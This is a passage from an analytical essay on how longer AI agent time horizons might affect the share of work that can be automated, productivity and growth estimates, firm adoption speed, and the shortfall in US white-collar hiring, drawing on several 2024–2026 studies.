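| 99% | 35 seconds | 0% | 2 minutes | 0% |

At recent rates, the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles twice in seven to nine months. Over that time, the share of human work they can do rises by half if the job requires 50% reliability and about sevenfold if it requires 90%, but doesn't change if it requires 99%. Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% lowers the share by slightly more than the two doublings raise it.

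At 80% reliability, automating 17% of the work could raise output per worker by at most a fifth, and automating 37% could raise it by at most about three fifths. These limits assume that the mix of tasks stays fixed and that no one spends time checking the work.

People in real jobs probably don't divide their time so evenly across task lengths. If they spent half of it on tasks of one to four hours, the automatable share would rise quickly as the horizon passed through that range and slowly before and after. The MIT study of office tasks found a much flatter curve of success rate against task length. On that curve, a modest rise in an agent's success rate could make tasks of nearly every length automatable at about the same time.

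The calculation also uses a horizon measured on tasks like those in the job. If reviewers reject 30% of passing work, the horizon drops to 41 minutes and the share at 50% reliability falls from 40% to 25%.

### Models that use task length or difficulty

Tadepalli makes a similar calculation with real data, though only for AI research. It treats agents as able to do the share of researchers' working hours spent on tasks shorter than the time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution for long tasks, so the share of work in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). The estimate of k is 1.31, based on 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

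If people still had to do half of the work, two doublings would reduce their share to about 8%. But Tadepalli's range for k runs from 0.52, which would leave people with 24% of the work, to 1.87, which would leave them with under 4%. METR chose its tasks to measure agents, and long tasks are expensive to time, so the tasks may not reflect how much of researchers' time goes on projects lasting weeks or months. If long projects take up more time than the tasks suggest, the estimate of k is too high and automation would be slower.

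Tadepalli assumes that an agent can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. In this model, the choice of a 50% or 80% horizon doesn't affect the rate of growth, but it greatly affects the level. For an agent whose 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% multiplies the human share of the work by about eight, for example from 10% to about 80%.

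The share of work that agents could automate is also of little use without enough computation to run them. Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without more researchers or more computation. For that to happen, agents must take over more tasks and do more work per unit of computation. Both happened fast enough in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The more robust result is that efficiency, the work done per unit of computation, was the tighter limit in 80% of the cases. Agents might therefore become able to do most research tasks before there is enough computation for them to do most of the research.

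Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) also has AI taking over tasks in order of difficulty, but across the whole economy. Their scenarios differ in how this difficulty, which they call complexity, is distributed across tasks. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, people keep finding work and wages can keep rising. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation frees workers faster than investment creates uses for them. A time horizon can show how fast AI is progressing to harder tasks, but the outcome depends on how much work is still too difficult for it, which measurements of agents don't show.

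### Models that multiply a share by a saving

Other economists multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the gain on each. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the best-known small one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) represents it, in a comparison of growth scenarios, as an extra 0.12 percentage points of growth a year, or about 1.2% over ten years. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the usual argument for small estimates is that only a limited share of tasks can be automated at a profit, and that the measured savings come mostly from tasks that are easy for AI, while more complex work that depends on context will be harder.

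*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a much larger gain, about 20% over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) by the expected rise in productivity on those tasks (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%). The 175.1% figure is based on an experiment in which people worked 1.81 times as fast with AI, and on the assumption that better models will cut the time tasks take by a further 8% a year.

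The larger estimate differs from Acemoglu's partly because of which tasks each treats as worth automating. It assumes that running the models costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages, and it doesn't exclude any affected tasks as unprofitable. If only a quarter of those tasks were profitable to automate, the gain would fall to 5%.

The multiplication also leaves out weak links. People who become 175% more productive at a task save about 64% of the time it took. If the rest of their work takes as long as before, the gain should be calculated from the time saved, and using 64% in place of 175.1% reduces it from 20% to about 7%. Both estimates also fix the list of affected tasks in advance. Longer horizons would add tasks to the list, so a small estimate made in 2024 is weak evidence about the effect of agents that can work for the equivalent of days.

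At the other extreme, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. One year at 30% would equal nearly 13 years of growth at the recent trend of 2.07%.

Growth on that scale would require AI to automate research as well as production, and weak links matter in research too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes models by Aghion and colleagues and by Jones and Tonetti in which the parts of the economy that are hard to improve hold back growth even when AI can produce ideas. It describes another 2026 model in which runaway growth is possible despite such bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast automation advances, and longer horizons would matter more if the remaining human tasks also disappeared quickly.

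### How quickly firms adopt agents

A profitable use of agents may still take years to spread. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such obstacles as permanent, and want research on how to make drug testing faster.

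Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with the view of many heads of AI companies, who have predicted a century of progress within a few years. On that view, sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is as close to automating research as results on tests with checkable answers suggest. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced.

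The argument for slow adoption draws on earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor place AI in the same broad category as electricity and the internet. They argue that adoption can lag decades behind invention in some fields, largely for safety reasons.

Agents could spread faster than electricity did because they can use the computers, files and software that firms already have. The length of task they can complete also affects how much a firm must change. An agent that can only do ten-minute tasks needs someone to divide up the work and put it back together. One that could reliably do a month's work might work from a brief, as an outside contractor does, with little change to how the firm is organised. Agents that can complete longer tasks could therefore be adopted faster, as well as automate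 a larger share of work. Longer tasks would do much less to reduce delays caused by clinical trials, licensing rules or managers who can't tell whether the work is good.

AI use is growing fast. However, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis from June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most American firms were still using AI lightly or not at all. The effects on total productivity appeared small. Productivity growth had picked up recently, but they thought the causes probably predated the spread of generative AI.

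Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, reached a similar judgement in November. Furman sees signs that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls them "debatable and not large" and gives no figure for the gain. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman did estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. These estimates measure the effects of spending on AI and of shareholders feeling richer, so they would be the same even if the data centres had not yet done any useful work.

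### Missing white-collar jobs

The clearest sign in the labour market that AI may be automating work is a shortage of new office jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

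The report finds that employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying more off. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level work was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed across the whole economy. We might expect this if AI were taking over the routine tasks that firms give to beginners.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the gap. Agents working alone can't have caused the early part of the decline, because the best measured time horizon in April 2023 was about three and a half minutes. Chatbots that helped existing staff might have contributed, and some firms may have held back hiring because they expected AI to improve.

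The figures for entry-level jobs have a similar problem. The average for 2021 to 2026 includes the hiring boom. If the industries that now use AI most hired unusually many beginners during the boom, their share would have dropped even without AI. The Federal Reserve paper found only small and mixed effects on the labour market, although its analysis is several months older.

Researchers could help separate these causes by comparing firms in the same industry that hired at similar rates before 2023 but later adopted agents to different degrees. They would also need to track what happened to the work. A firm that stops hiring junior analysts may have given their tasks to agents, given them to senior staff who use AI, or stopped doing them. Only the first is the kind of automation that a time horizon could help predict.
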